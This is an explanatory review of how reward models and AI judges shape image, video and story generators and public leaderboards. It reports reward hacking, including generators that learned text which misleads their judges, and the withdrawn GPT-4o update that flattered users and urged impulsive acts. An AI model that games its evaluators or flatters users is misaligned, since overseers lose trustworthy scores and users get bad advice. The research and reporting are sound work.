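|---|---|---|---|
| Six segments of the original in a new order | 47.7% | 60.8% | 100% |
| 8 to 12 frames of the original, each held until the next | 39.8% | 71.6% | 93% |
| New movement between fixed frames | 56.8% | 84.7% | 100% |
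| One detail of the prompt changed | 66.2% | 78.9% | 98% |
| 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | 76.8% | 80.5% | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 69.2% | 76.3% | 98% |
| Weaker generator, 5 billion parameters | 82.4% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Weakest generator, 1.3 billion parameters | 72.9% | 81.6% | 100% |

The first two edits reuse the original's frames, so each frame looks as good as before and only the movement suffers. On these edits, the median reward model did worse than guessing, because of ties rather than a preference for the damaged videos. Some models give few distinct scores and often tie, and one tied on 61% of all pairs. Without ties, the medians are 53.1% for the reordered segments and 54.2% for the held frames, so most of the models barely responded to the damage.

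Some models, such as PickScore, score each frame separately, so reordering the frames can change the score only by changing which ones are sampled. Other models process several frames together but still don't use their order well. With more frames, VideoReward, the best model on both edits, rose to 66.1% on reordered segments and 82.3% on held frames. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, improved on held frames but got worse at detecting reordered segments. Repeated frames are easier to detect in a denser sample, but detecting a change of order requires relating moments that are far apart.

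Benchmarks based on human choices don't reveal this weakness. The nine models' rankings on five published benchmarks had correlations of −0.15 to +0.37 with their ranking on reordered segments, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues found a likely reason. On VideoGen-RewardBench, a rule based only on which two generators made the videos predicts people's choices 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward. A reward model can therefore do well by recognising the look of a strong generator, which is also what most of the models in the table do best.

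A reward model that fails when a clip is cut into six pieces and rearranged would score a generator little or no higher for getting a sequence of events right. The failure doesn't show how often the model scores real output wrongly, because generators rarely scramble clips this way.

### Training on damaged videos

Pairs that need no labels are easy to make, so the researchers made another 160,000 for training. They trained one reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone. A second, IsoVRM-VR, started from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human choices. The table compares both models with VideoReward on benchmarks of human preferences, excluding ties.

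| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2, which used no human preference labels, came within about two points of VideoReward on two benchmarks and beat it on a third. The clearest gain is on VBench-2.0, which includes videos from two generators that were not in VideoReward's training data. Compared with people's choices, VideoReward underrated both of these generators and overrated the two it was trained on. Five of the eight kinds of damage use the same generator for both videos, so a model trained on them has less opportunity to learn which generators usually win. The MJ-Bench-Video row covers only 116 pairs, so IsoVRM-VR's 2.6-point gain there amounts to about three pairs.

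Both models also learned to detect the damage. On new prompts, they preferred the original over reordered segments 84.9% and 89.5% of the time, and reached at least 99% on six of the eight edits. But both models were trained on the same eight edits, so the scores don't show whether they would detect other kinds of damage.

Li and colleagues then trained a video generator with each of the three reward models and had people compare the results on 80 prompts, in three rounds. People preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of comparisons, and preferred the one trained with IsoVRM-VR to the VideoReward one in 57.1%. These preferences are slight, and any two rounds of judging agreed on only 59% of comparisons, so they might not hold in a larger test.

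Automatic scoring on VBench-2.0 gave similarly fragile results. Across 18 qualities, the generator trained with IsoVRM-VR averaged 51.5 and the one trained with VideoReward averaged 49.0, but VideoReward's generator is slightly ahead if consistency between viewpoints and diversity are excluded. On the benchmark's test of motion order, the generator scored 19.9 before training, 17.7 after training with IsoVRM-Q2 and 13.8 after training with IsoVRM-VR. Both reward models could recognise a scrambled clip, but training with them evidently did not teach the generator to put movements in the right order. This may be partly because the videos it produced during training seldom had scrambled frames, so the reward models had little scrambling to penalise.

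### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Damage lowers a video's quality when nobody asked for it, but an artist may want the same effect. *Position* tests whether reward models can distinguish the two cases when the prompt states the artist's wish explicitly.

The researchers took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add two to four undesirable qualities to each, such as poor lighting or smudged detail. These qualities came from the descriptions of bad images in VisionReward's rating manual. An image generator made one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version, and each reward model had to pick the picture that fitted the altered caption. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and a check found that its judgements agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

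| Model | Picked the picture that fitted the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP, without preference training | 96.5% |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
| GPT-5, as a judge | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

CLIP and BLIP could match these captions to pictures, so difficulty understanding the captions does not explain the errors. PickScore did as well as GPT-5, while HPSv3, the most accurate of the specialised models on ordinary preferences, picked the wrong picture most of the time. These results vary too much to support *Position*'s conclusion that reward models in general perform very poorly here. *Position* suggests that HPSv3 did badly because a confidence threshold kept contested pairs out of its training set, but no experiment has tested this.

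Edits to emotion can be more tightly controlled. The researchers generated happy faces and then changed only the expression, to anger, fear or sadness. Even when the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 more often scored the happy face higher. It scored the matching face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, compared with 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

The paper also tests 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 scored a clean AI image of the same subject 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect. This comparison is less controlled, because the two pictures differ in composition and origin as well as in the effect. About 10,000 paintings also scored low, averaging 5.86, but that comparison is less controlled too, because the AI images that outscored them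 came from other prompts.

A generator trained on such scores can stop following these requests. DanceFlux is a version of Flux trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the altered captions, the image it generated fit the request no better than its image from the plain caption.

If most users want attractive pictures, developers have good reason to make beauty the default when a prompt doesn't specify a style. They can still serve users who ask for something else. According to the paper, Google's Nano Banana produces both conventional and deliberately ugly images well. A stronger argument against correcting a reward model's bias toward beauty is that requests for other styles may be too rare to justify the effort. If they make up one prompt in a hundred, a reward model that gets all of them wrong loses only one percentage point of held-out agreement, so an ordinary benchmark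 would not reveal the problem.

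## What happens when generators are trained against these rewards

A benchmark tests a reward model on existing outputs, but in training the generator changes in response to the scores. To find out whether it really improves, researchers use the same design as Gao and colleagues. They train the generator on one evaluator's scores and periodically have it respond to a fixed set of test prompts. The responses are then scored by that evaluator and by a reference judge that isn't used to train the generator. If both scores rise, the generator is also improving by a standard it wasn't trained to meet. If only the training evaluator's score rises, the generator is reward hacking.

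Raychev and colleagues recorded a clear case with a 4-billion-parameter story generator. Between steps 320 and 460 of training, its Elo rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but a 300-point drop on the reference judge's scale means that this judge would choose the step-320 generator's story over the step-460 generator's about 85% of the time.

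The method's reliability depends on the quality of the reference judge. If both evaluators have the same bias, both scores rise when the generator exploits it.

### More accurate judges, weaker story writers

Raychev and colleagues trained smaller judges on the verdicts of a reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned on Reddit votes for 21,000 pairs of stories. Direct-verdict judges answer only "A" or "B" and learned by imitating the reference judge's labels. Reasoning judges write out their thinking first and learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching the right verdict. The team then trained story generators with each kind of judge. At every step, the generator wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge compared them in both orders, and online DPO made the winning story more likely.

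On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct-verdict judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, training against the direct-verdict judge produced the better story generator, according to the reference judge. The table gives the difference between the two generators' best ratings. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and the last column converts each difference into a win rate.

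| Generator | Training judge | Lead with direct verdicts, in Elo points | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 | 4 | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

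The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which comparisons went into the ratings. Each result comes from a single training run, and a different random seed might give a different lead. Four of the eight settings also use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so they aren't four independent tests of the judging format. If the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge happened to be poor, all four results would suffer.

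A second experiment kept the format the same. The team saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a generator. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better story writer than the 300-step version. This again compares single runs, but the two versions differ only in how long the judge had trained.

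Larger differences in judges' accuracy usually did affect how good the generator became. With direct verdicts, a 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at 961 points when trained with a trained judge, compared with 476 for the same judge before training. Larger direct-verdict judges also produced better generators, even when the judge was bigger than the generator. Training helped reasoning judges less reliably. The trained judge's generator reached a higher peak (803 against 542), but by step 460 it had fallen behind the untrained judge's generator.

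Raychev and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why accuracy is a poor guide. Let Δ measure how much training has shifted the generator towards the better story in a pair and away from the worse one. In DPO, a correct label gives the loss −log σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −log σ(−βΔ), where σ is the logistic function. The gradients of the two losses differ by β∇Δ, which varies from pair to pair, so some wrong labels harm training more than others.

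Suppose two judges each get 20% of a fixed set of pairs wrong. One makes scattered mistakes, which largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. The other's mistakes come from choosing the story with a twist ending whenever there is one, so they all push the generator towards twist endings. As the generator writes more twists during training, the second judge gets more pairs wrong. The team did not measure whether the reasoning judges' mistakes followed such a pattern.

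### A reference judge trained on Reddit votes

The reference judge in these experiments was trained on Reddit votes and human-written stories. A high rating therefore predicts that the forum's readers would upvote a story, which doesn't necessarily mean the story is good. Nobody checked the judge's ratings of the generated stories against human ratings.

Its design may also favour generators trained with direct-verdict judges. The reference judge gives direct verdicts and comes from the same Qwen3 family as all the training judges. Raychev and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of their base models. If so, the direct-verdict judges might resemble the reference judge more closely than the reasoning judges do, and their generators would earn higher ratings without writing better stories.

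The team ran one check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which compared stories from the best generators of each kind on 40 prompts in each of two settings. It picked the direct-verdict generator's story 17 times in one setting and 25 times in the other, or 42 times out of 80 overall. The reference judge's ratings imply about 27 and 33 wins. Win rates calculated from ratings are rough, but both shortfalls are larger than chance alone would usually produce, so the two judges probably disagree about which stories are better. The seven-out-of-eight result is good evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead, but it only weakly supports the claim that direct verdicts lead to better fiction.

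### Reasoning judges that led to higher scores

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge to score answers to general instructions from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with and without reasoning, to reproduce its scores. They then used GRPO to train three different generators against each judge for up to 1,200 steps.

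For each training judge, the table shows its agreement with the reference judge (100 is perfect) and how the generators' reference scores changed.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
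| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned only from rewards | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned only from rewards | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

Agreement did not predict which judges would lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement led to it, while a much smaller one with lower agreement did not. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet training against them produced very different generators. Training scores did not reveal the hacking either, because the generators got almost the highest possible scores from nearly every training judge. Using a larger judge without reasoning delayed the hacking but did not prevent it, and a penalty on KL divergence did not prevent it either.

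How much the judge reasoned also mattered. Compared with a judge that used about 200 tokens per answer, one that learned to reason in about 43 agreed less with the reference judge, at 79.9, and its generators hacked the reward more severely. The best results came from a judge that used nearly 1,000 tokens.

When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the generators had learned to write text that misleads judges. The reference scores had risen because the reference judge was misled too. The researchers tried several changes to its instructions, but it still failed to catch the problem. One of these generators, built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

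This failure is more worrying than a falling reference score because both scores rose together, as they would have if the generator had improved. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, also gave high marks on a different set of prompts. People discovered the failure only by reading the outputs.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in their tasks, training algorithms and reference judges, but the most informative difference is how the reasoning judges were trained. Liu and colleagues first trained theirs to copy the reference judge's written reasoning. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge gives only verdicts, so they trained their reasoning judges with rewards for correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues also trained judges with rewards alone, and those judges led to reward hacking, which is consistent with Raychev and colleagues' results.

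Both results may reflect how closely the training judge resembled the reference judge. A direct-verdict judge did better when the reference judge gave direct verdicts, and a reasoning judge did better when it had learned to reason like the reference judge. In each case, the generator trained against a near copy of the judge that later evaluated it. Researchers could separate the effect of resemblance from quality by having both kinds of reference judge and a panel of readers compare the same generated stories.

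The length of training may also matter. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the generators' reference scores climbed slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. The main story experiments stopped at about 460 steps, so the story generators might have learned similar tricks with more training, although steps in the two algorithms aren't equivalent.

On general tasks, how informative a benchmark is seems to depend on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of that name, finds that a reward model's score on it strongly predicts how well the model works for best-of-n selection. That makes sense, because best-of-n doesn't change the generator, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kind of output. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the generator came from the same family of models.

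*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between a reward model's accuracy on this benchmark and the quality of the generator trained against it. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better predictor. A developer training a story generator would therefore learn more from testing reward models on story prompts like those in the training set than from a general leaderboard.

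Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *RewardBench 2* cites a finding that training is affected by both a reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores for a single prompt. For example, two reward models could both rank four stories correctly, one with scores of 1, 3, 6 and 9 and the other with scores of 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03. They would be equally accurate, but with a basic policy gradient method the generator would learn almost nothing from the second. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, which makes small gaps usable but also magnifies any noise in them.

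### What image generators learn to draw

Reward hacking is easier to spot in pictures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao et al., 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with several rewards and compared the faults each produced. HPS scored pictures on predicted human preference, and two other rewards scored how well they matched the prompt. One was the object detector Grounding DINO, and the other was a vision-language model (called ORM in the paper) fine-tuned to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes.

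Training with HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Training with the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Each reward generally raised scores from evaluators that measure similar things and lowered scores from the others. For example, the generator trained on HPS scored higher on a separate measure of beauty but got worse at including the right objects.

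Some faults appeared with every reward. The pictures contained bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. If the prompt specifies a bicycle and an object detector finds one, a second, overlapping bicycle need not lower the score. HPS scores the overall impression, which a deformed hand in a colourful scene may barely affect.

Combining HPS with the detector made training more stable and the gains more even, but the images stayed over-saturated. Combining rewards helps when one penalises flaws that the others don't, but neither of these reliably penalises deformed objects, so the combination could not fix those either.

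To test this directly, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and a visibly faulty one for the same prompt. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, no better than guessing. Two measures of beauty and image quality did so in only about 40%, so they more often scored the faulty picture higher. ImageReward did best of the existing models, at 68%.

The detector, ORM and UnifiedReward failed differently, by often giving both pictures the same score. The detector tied on 143 pairs, ORM on 149 and UnifiedReward on 92. When UnifiedReward did give different scores, it was right 78% of the time. A tie gives the generator no training signal, so these rewards mostly leave faults uncorrected instead of encouraging them.

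### A small detector for visible faults

Hong and colleagues built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, from only about 200 example images. They didn't retrain a model. They asked an existing vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and had an automatic procedure rewrite the question repeatedly, using examples that the model had got wrong. The score is

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

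where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. If it assigns 60% to "no" and 20% to "yes", the picture scores 0.75. ArtifactReward chose the clean picture in 80% of the test pairs.

The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the other rewards. GPT-4o scored the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge. Each arrow in the table shows the change from adding ArtifactReward.

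| Reward | Realism, 1-billion generator | Realism, 7-billion generator | Beauty, 7-billion generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

The smaller generator's scores complicate the paper's account, because every reward raised its realism, as scored by GPT-4o, above the untrained level, even without ArtifactReward. The larger generator, which was more realistic before training, fits the account better. Training with HPS alone raised its beauty score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47.

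ArtifactReward raised realism in every row, usually by more than switching between the other rewards did. It also lowered the beauty score when used with HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o's beauty scores partly reward the saturation that they consider a fault. The evidence for improvement comes mostly from automatic judges, and people might weigh realism against beauty differently. A generator trained against ArtifactReward for long enough might also learn to produce faults that the detector misses.

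### Every story starts the same way

A generator can also fail by becoming repetitive, even if no single output is bad. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the best 4-billion-parameter generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge began with the same line. This didn't lower its ratings, because the reference judge compared stories for one prompt at a time and so couldn't detect repetition across prompts. Variety therefore needs to be measured separately from quality.

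*DiverseGRPO* (2025), which studies image generators, traces the problem to rewards that score each output by itself. Suppose a generator produces several styles, and style k makes up a share pₖ of its output and earns an average reward rₖ. With r̄ as the average over all styles, training changes the shares roughly according to an equation from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation:

dpₖ/dt = pₖ(rₖ − r̄)

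The logarithm of the ratio between two styles' shares then grows at a constant rate equal to the difference in their rewards. If the styles start out equally common and one receives just 0.1 more reward, it makes up 99.3% of the output after 50 units of training time. A style can therefore nearly disappear without receiving a low reward, as long as its reward is slightly lower than the other's and training continues.

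Keeping the generator close to its original version limits this, but perhaps not by much. In theory, fully trained DPO multiplies the original odds between two styles by exp(g/β), where g is the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores. If a judge picks one style over the other 55% of the time, g = 0.2. With β = 0.02, the value Raychev and colleagues used in most runs, the odds of that style grow more than 20,000-fold. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the calculation shows how a mild preference for one opening line could put that line in nearly all the stories.

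A developer who chose β only by the reference judge's rating would pick the setting that protects least against sameness. The peak rating rose from about 380 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest limit tested.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes how image generators also converge on the styles, compositions and colours that their reward model scores highly. It calls this "preference mode collapse" and identifies DivGenBench as the first benchmark designed to measure it.

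### Where variety disappears during training

Open models let researchers measure variety after each stage of training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive versions of the language model OLMo 32B continue published stories from their opening parts. The first had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, the third had then gone through DPO on preference pairs, and the fourth had then trained on tasks with checkable answers.

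When the first version of the model continued stories from *The New Yorker*, style varied from one continuation to another at six times the human level. This variation fell to 0.84 of the human level after imitation training and 0.49 after DPO, then stayed about the same. Most of the decline came before any preference training, so reward models and preference labels can't be the only cause. The first version's wide variation partly reflected unstable writing, so it wasn't a strength.

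Another comparison points more directly to preferences. When each version continued the same opening five times, the variation among the five continuations fell by 17% after imitation and by about 60% in total after DPO. The later versions also wrote blander stories. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human originals, 47% of the first version's continuations and 7.5% of the last version's. Li, Zhu and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the training data caused these changes, and they didn't test whether readers notice them.

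Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of specific habits in models' stories. They asked four models from different developers to write a story, without specifying a topic, and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker". More than half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and the name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

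One of the four models was from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data is public. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text but more common in the stories used in later training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for imitation, 8.0% of those for DPO and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. Even so, fewer than 4% of all these stories contained any of the words, so the model wasn't simply copying what it saw most often.

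This pattern would fit a small preference that training amplifies, but the study doesn't establish that such a preference exists. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words only in the winning stories. If the losing stories mention lighthouses just as often, the labels wouldn't train the model to favour lighthouses. Counting the words in the losing stories too would be a simple test.

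### Closer to a typical story than people are to one another

Different models also write stories with similar plots. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had ten language models write stories for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each of which already had stories by different people. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, they chose the model's story 91% of the time.

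An automatic method that had agreed with the annotators 82% of the time in a test then made the same kind of choice for 53,240 sets of three stories. For most models, it rated a second story by the same model closer than the alternative in 80% to 90% of cases. For people, it rated a second human story closer only 31% of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's.

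Geometry accounts for this. If human stories are points scattered around a centre, the typical distance between two of them is about 1.4 (√2) times their typical distance from the centre. A story written near the centre will therefore typically be closer to a human story than another human story is. A model that always writes such stories would also do well with a judge that compares each story with what readers usually like. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, or telling the model what to avoid did little to restore variety.

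### Rewarding unusual stories

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025), Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues tried to correct the problem by changing the training. They first compared existing models with Reddit writers, using a reward model trained on upvotes to measure quality. Stories by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other commercial models scored higher than the human stories for quality but far lower for variety. Even when GPT-4o was asked to write something different each time, its stories were less varied than the human ones.

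Their method makes the generator learn most from stories that readers liked and that differ from the rest. They calculate each story's average distance from the other stories for the same prompt, in meaning, style or both. They then multiply each pair's DPO loss by the winning story's distance, rescaled so that the average weight is 1 and the most typical story gets 0. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, wrote stories almost as varied as the human ones, with a quality score near GPT-4o's.

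Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them.

| Comparison | Contains the best story | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| New method against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| New method against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The advantage over GPT-4o is clear, but some of it comes from training on Reddit stories, which the ordinary DPO model was also trained on. Comparing against that model isolates the effect of the new weighting. In that comparison, the difference in quality could be due to chance, and the evaluators agreed only slightly about which set was more varied. The evaluators read summaries, so they couldn't judge the prose.

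Some of the variety may come from stories that stray from the prompt. For a prompt in which someone comforts a trembling new king, GPT-4o wrote two nearly identical stories about a newly crowned king who doubts himself and is reassured by his beloved. The new method's stories included one about a bear prince facing an arranged marriage and one about a couple sheltering from a storm, which seems to have little to do with a king, at least judging by its summary. A measure of distance between stories rewards difference equally whether or not a story follows the prompt.

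The method depends on having many stories per prompt. With at most four, quality fell, probably because a larger share of the winning stories had a weight of 0. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality but lost some variety. Chung and colleagues used a fixed set of human stories, so their experiments don't show whether the weighting would work in online training, where the generator learns from its own stories, which may already resemble one another.

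*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* questions whether such methods preserve the kinds of variety that matter in fiction. It tracks stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, which measures based on vocabulary or general similarity can miss. Both became less varied even in models trained with techniques meant to protect variety. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data slightly and implicitly favor certain arcs and openings, and that training amplifies this bias.

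## What released systems and public leaderboards reveal

Released systems can show that biased feedback affects real users and rankings, but they rarely show that a particular reward model was the cause. In a training experiment, researchers can change the reward and keep everything else fixed, whereas a company that updates a product usually changes the data, the training and several rewards together, and publishes little about any of them.

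### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

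OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

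This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.50. If that weight falls below about 54%, the flattering answer scores higher and training starts to favor it.

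The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the flattery. Neither account reports a training run with only the thumbs signal removed, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured flattery specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

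The user trial could not have independently checked the new reward, because the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, that tendency raises both the training reward and the trial result, much as both judges were misled in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. The last change is hard because users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, while the effects of bad advice may take months to appear.

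### How votes become a ranking

Public leaderboards collect preferences on a larger scale. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena, which grew out of the research group LMSYS and its Chatbot Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

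Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how to add the effect of presentation to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖzₖ)))

Here β_A and β_B are the two generators' strengths, zₖ is the difference between the answers on style feature k, and γₖ is the effect of that feature on votes. Before normalising, LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The fit estimates every β and γ together, and the leaderboard ranks the generators by β alone.

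| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalised differences are in standard deviations, as is usual, and two generators are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes. Each coefficient depends on which other features are in the formula. The coefficient for lists falls by nearly three quarters when the fit also includes length, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

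The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and the top model stayed first. LMSYS acknowledges that these results are observational. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, the adjustment may attribute votes to length when voters were rewarding the explanation, and the model loses rank for being thorough. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to settle this, similar to the controlled edits described earlier.

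In April 2025, Arena added emojis and tone to the formula, using a language model to classify each chatbot's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to mock them. If so, the tone was part of following the request, and correcting for it would remove some credit the chatbot deserved.

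### Llama 4 and its experimental version

Meta released Llama 4 that same month. Its announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. The version people could download was different.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on Arena's ordinary leaderboard and fifth after Arena adjusted for length and formatting. It also fell when Arena adjusted for emojis and tone. Arena's operators published more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version, in which it tended to write longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

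The operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the model was "customized" for human preference, and they changed their policy. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The report also said that the entry did not explicitly break the rules. Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast, in remarks Willison also quoted, that tuning a version to rank near the top had been "relatively easy" and that the released model was not tuned this way.

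These ranks show that tuning for voters can matter a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from presentation. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by only three places, while 30 places separated it from the released one. The rest of the gap may have come from tone, other habits that voters like or better answers. Many models also had nearly equal scores, so a small difference in votes could change a rank considerably. Meta has not said whether it trained the experimental version with a reward model, so the case is evidence of a bias in votes but only suggestive about reward models.

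### Leaderboards after Llama 4

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, require a developer that enters a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the entry if the versions differ. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other institutions, criticised this private testing and counted 27 variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. According to 404 Media, the operators accepted some of the paper's criticisms and disputed some of its numbers. A developer that tests many variants privately can pick one that scored well by luck. After 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena normally requires, a rating has a standard error of roughly 11 points, so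 the best of 27 equally good variants would appear about 22 points better than it is.

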